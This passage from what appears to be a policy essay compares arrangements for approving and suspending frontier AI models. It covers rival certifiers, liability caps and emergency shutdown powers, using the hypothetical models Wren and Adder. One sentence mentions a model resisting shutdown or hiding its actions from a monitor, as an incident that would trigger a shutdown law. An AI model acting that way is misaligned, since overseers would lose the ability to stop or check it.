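Deadlines can also make officials careless. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that after Congress gave the FDA deadlines in 1992 for reviewing new drugs, approvals clustered just before those deadlines. Among 337 new drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label.

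The estimate for withdrawals is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 1.5 to 32. The drugs approved just before a deadline may also have differed in other ways, although the results held up when Carpenter and colleagues compared similar drugs. They suspect that officials cut short the final work on warnings and outside advice. British recognition decisions also cluster at the deadline, though that doesn't show that they were worse. In September every decision was on time and the Route A median was exactly 60 days, so at least half of the Route A decisions must have come on or about the last day.

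Anthropic offers another option that limits the gatekeeper's discretion. The agency could act only if the developer had skipped a required step, if the outside evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's own findings showed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. This would protect Wren well. But if the lax certifier had cleared Adder, officials who knew it was dangerous would have to challenge the certifier's qualifications or working conditions instead of citing the danger.

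### How the six compare

| Arrangement | Delay for Wren | Protection from political abuse | Risk of a wrong release | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to publish certificates | Still waiting after 60 days | Weak: publicity only | No higher than with the gatekeeper alone | Gatekeeper |
| Certificate that obliges officials to give reasons | Reasons by day 35, but perhaps no release | Moderate | No higher than with the gatekeeper alone | Gatekeeper |
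| Rival approval below a threshold | Release on day 21, or no change if above the threshold | Strong below the threshold, none above it | High if the threshold misses a dangerous model | Certifier |
| Two certifiers agree | Release on day 21 | Strong | Moderate: needs one honest mistake as well as a lax certifier | Either certifier |
| Recognition on the British pattern | Decision by day 60 after a foreign approval | Moderate | Low while the gatekeeper can still reject | Gatekeeper, in its own country |
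| Published criteria, deadlines and courts | Decision by day 30, plus any appeal | Moderate, or strong if courts act quickly | Low, unless a missed deadline permits release | Gatekeeper, subject to the courts |

Of the six rules, only the two kinds of rival approval can release Wren against the gatekeeper's wishes, but they also allow certifiers' mistakes to release Adder. The right to publish, the duty to give reasons and court review can be combined, but all three leave the gatekeeper's veto in place. If Larkspur published the weights, nobody could withdraw the model under any of the six rules.

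### What would make rival approval safer?

Legislatures could add rules that make certifiers harder to manipulate, but each has a cost.

**Developers could be required to disclose every certifier they consult.** Larkspur would have to reveal that four certifiers had refused Adder before the fifth approved it, much as drug companies must tell the MHRA about refusals elsewhere. Certifiers should report each engagement when it begins, since a developer might leave out embarrassing ones. But developers would then have a reason to avoid strict certifiers, even when they wanted honest early advice. The rule could exempt informal tests that can't lead to a certificate, though developers might use those to find the most lenient certifier.

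**Assigned certifiers and a common fund.** Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, and that highly rated ones could be randomly assigned to developers in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from pooled funds. The Gujarat trial supports both ideas, but under random assignment a developer with a safe model could not avoid a hostile or incompetent certifier.

Suppose a lottery picks two of the five certifiers and both must approve a model. With the error rates assumed earlier for honest certifiers, about 2% of dangerous models would pass, compared with 18.5% when developers can try all five. But about 30% of safe models would fail, compared with almost none. If a third certifier settled disagreements, about 6% of dangerous models would pass and about 7% of safe models would fail.

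Someone must also run the lottery and the fund. If the gatekeeper did both, it could deny work to a certifier that criticised it. Khan questions whether a private system is necessary, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessors might be quicker to organise and more independent of the companies, though not of the government.

Each entry in **a public log of verdicts** could give the model's hash, the certifier, the date and the result, including refusals and abandoned tests. Researchers could then see which certifiers approved models that later caused trouble. But competitors could also use the log to learn a developer's plans, and criminals could use it to find the available model that was best at hacking. Delaying publication of the details would reduce both risks, but the public would know less when a release decision mattered most.

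**Certifier liability.** If victims of Adder could sue the certifier that approved it, a careless certifier would risk paying damages as well as losing its reputation. The FRONTIER Act would instead restrict such lawsuits. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives limits them to wilful misconduct and provides that a licensed verifier cannot be guilty of it if it followed its legal duties. Victims could not demand internal documents until the verifier had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

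Full liability could drive away good certifiers too. Suppose the lax certifier earns $1 million for clearing Adder and has a 1% chance of having to pay for $1 billion of damage. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it would turn the job down. If the law caps liability at $50 million, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the job becomes profitable. To deter the lax certifier on these invented figures, the cap would have to exceed $100 million, which is more than a small nonprofit could pay and perhaps more than it could insure. An honest certifier with the same exposure might refuse every doubtful model. Making certifiers liable only for negligence would help, but courts would first have to decide what counts as a competent test.

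### Keeping an emergency brake

If a rival registry could approve models, the gatekeeper's last defence against Adder would be an emergency power to suspend a model. Larkspur could switch the model off within hours of an order, but customers would bear some of the harm. A customer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions can slow security repairs and "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

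The FRONTIER Act would allow narrower orders that apply only to certain users or uses. Even a provisional order would have to state its preliminary basis, the conditions for lifting it, and any fixes that would solve the problem. A separate US House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, and Congress would receive a report.

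The Kill Switch Act's power applies only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor. It might therefore not cover Adder, which is dangerous because it helps criminals, not because it escapes control.

A suspension power could also undo the protection that rival approval gives Wren. If two certifiers cleared Wren on day 21 and officials suspended it the next day under a provisional FRONTIER Act order, it could stay off the market until about day 67. Larkspur would be worse off than under the original 60-day delay, and could not normally get a court to review the order until it became final.

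Courts could have a larger role from the start. An earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's main sponsors would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. For cases of imminent catastrophe, Anthropic suggests allowing provisional measures that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. This would let officials stop Adder immediately while limiting how long they could hold Wren without proof. The period would have to be short, because a few weeks off the market can be expensive for a company whose competitors release new models every few months.

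### Would the rival still be unofficial?

Under all these rules, a certifier would need a licence, take cases from a lottery, and get its pay from a common fund, and the gatekeeper could suspend models the certifier had approved. Critics could fairly call such a certifier a branch of the official system. Alternate DNS roots needed nobody's permission, which is why people who distrusted ICANN could use them. A government that wanted to silence a licensed certifier could revoke its licence or cut its funding without banning rivals.

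Supporters can reply that a certifier bound by law can still check the gatekeeper, as long as it can disagree without losing its work. Courts are official bodies, yet they overrule governments because ministers and presidents can't easily dismiss judges. A certifier could have similar protection if a body outside the gatekeeper's department issued its licence, only a court could revoke it, and a fixed levy on developers paid for its work.

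The reply works for that design but not for the FRONTIER Act, which would have the Commerce Department both license verifiers and suspend models. Even that design could fail if the same party controlled the licensing body and the gatekeeper, or if developers captured the certifiers.

Unlicensed certifiers would therefore still be useful. They could publish advisory certificates without joining the lottery or the fund, and they could criticise both the gatekeeper and the licensed certifiers.
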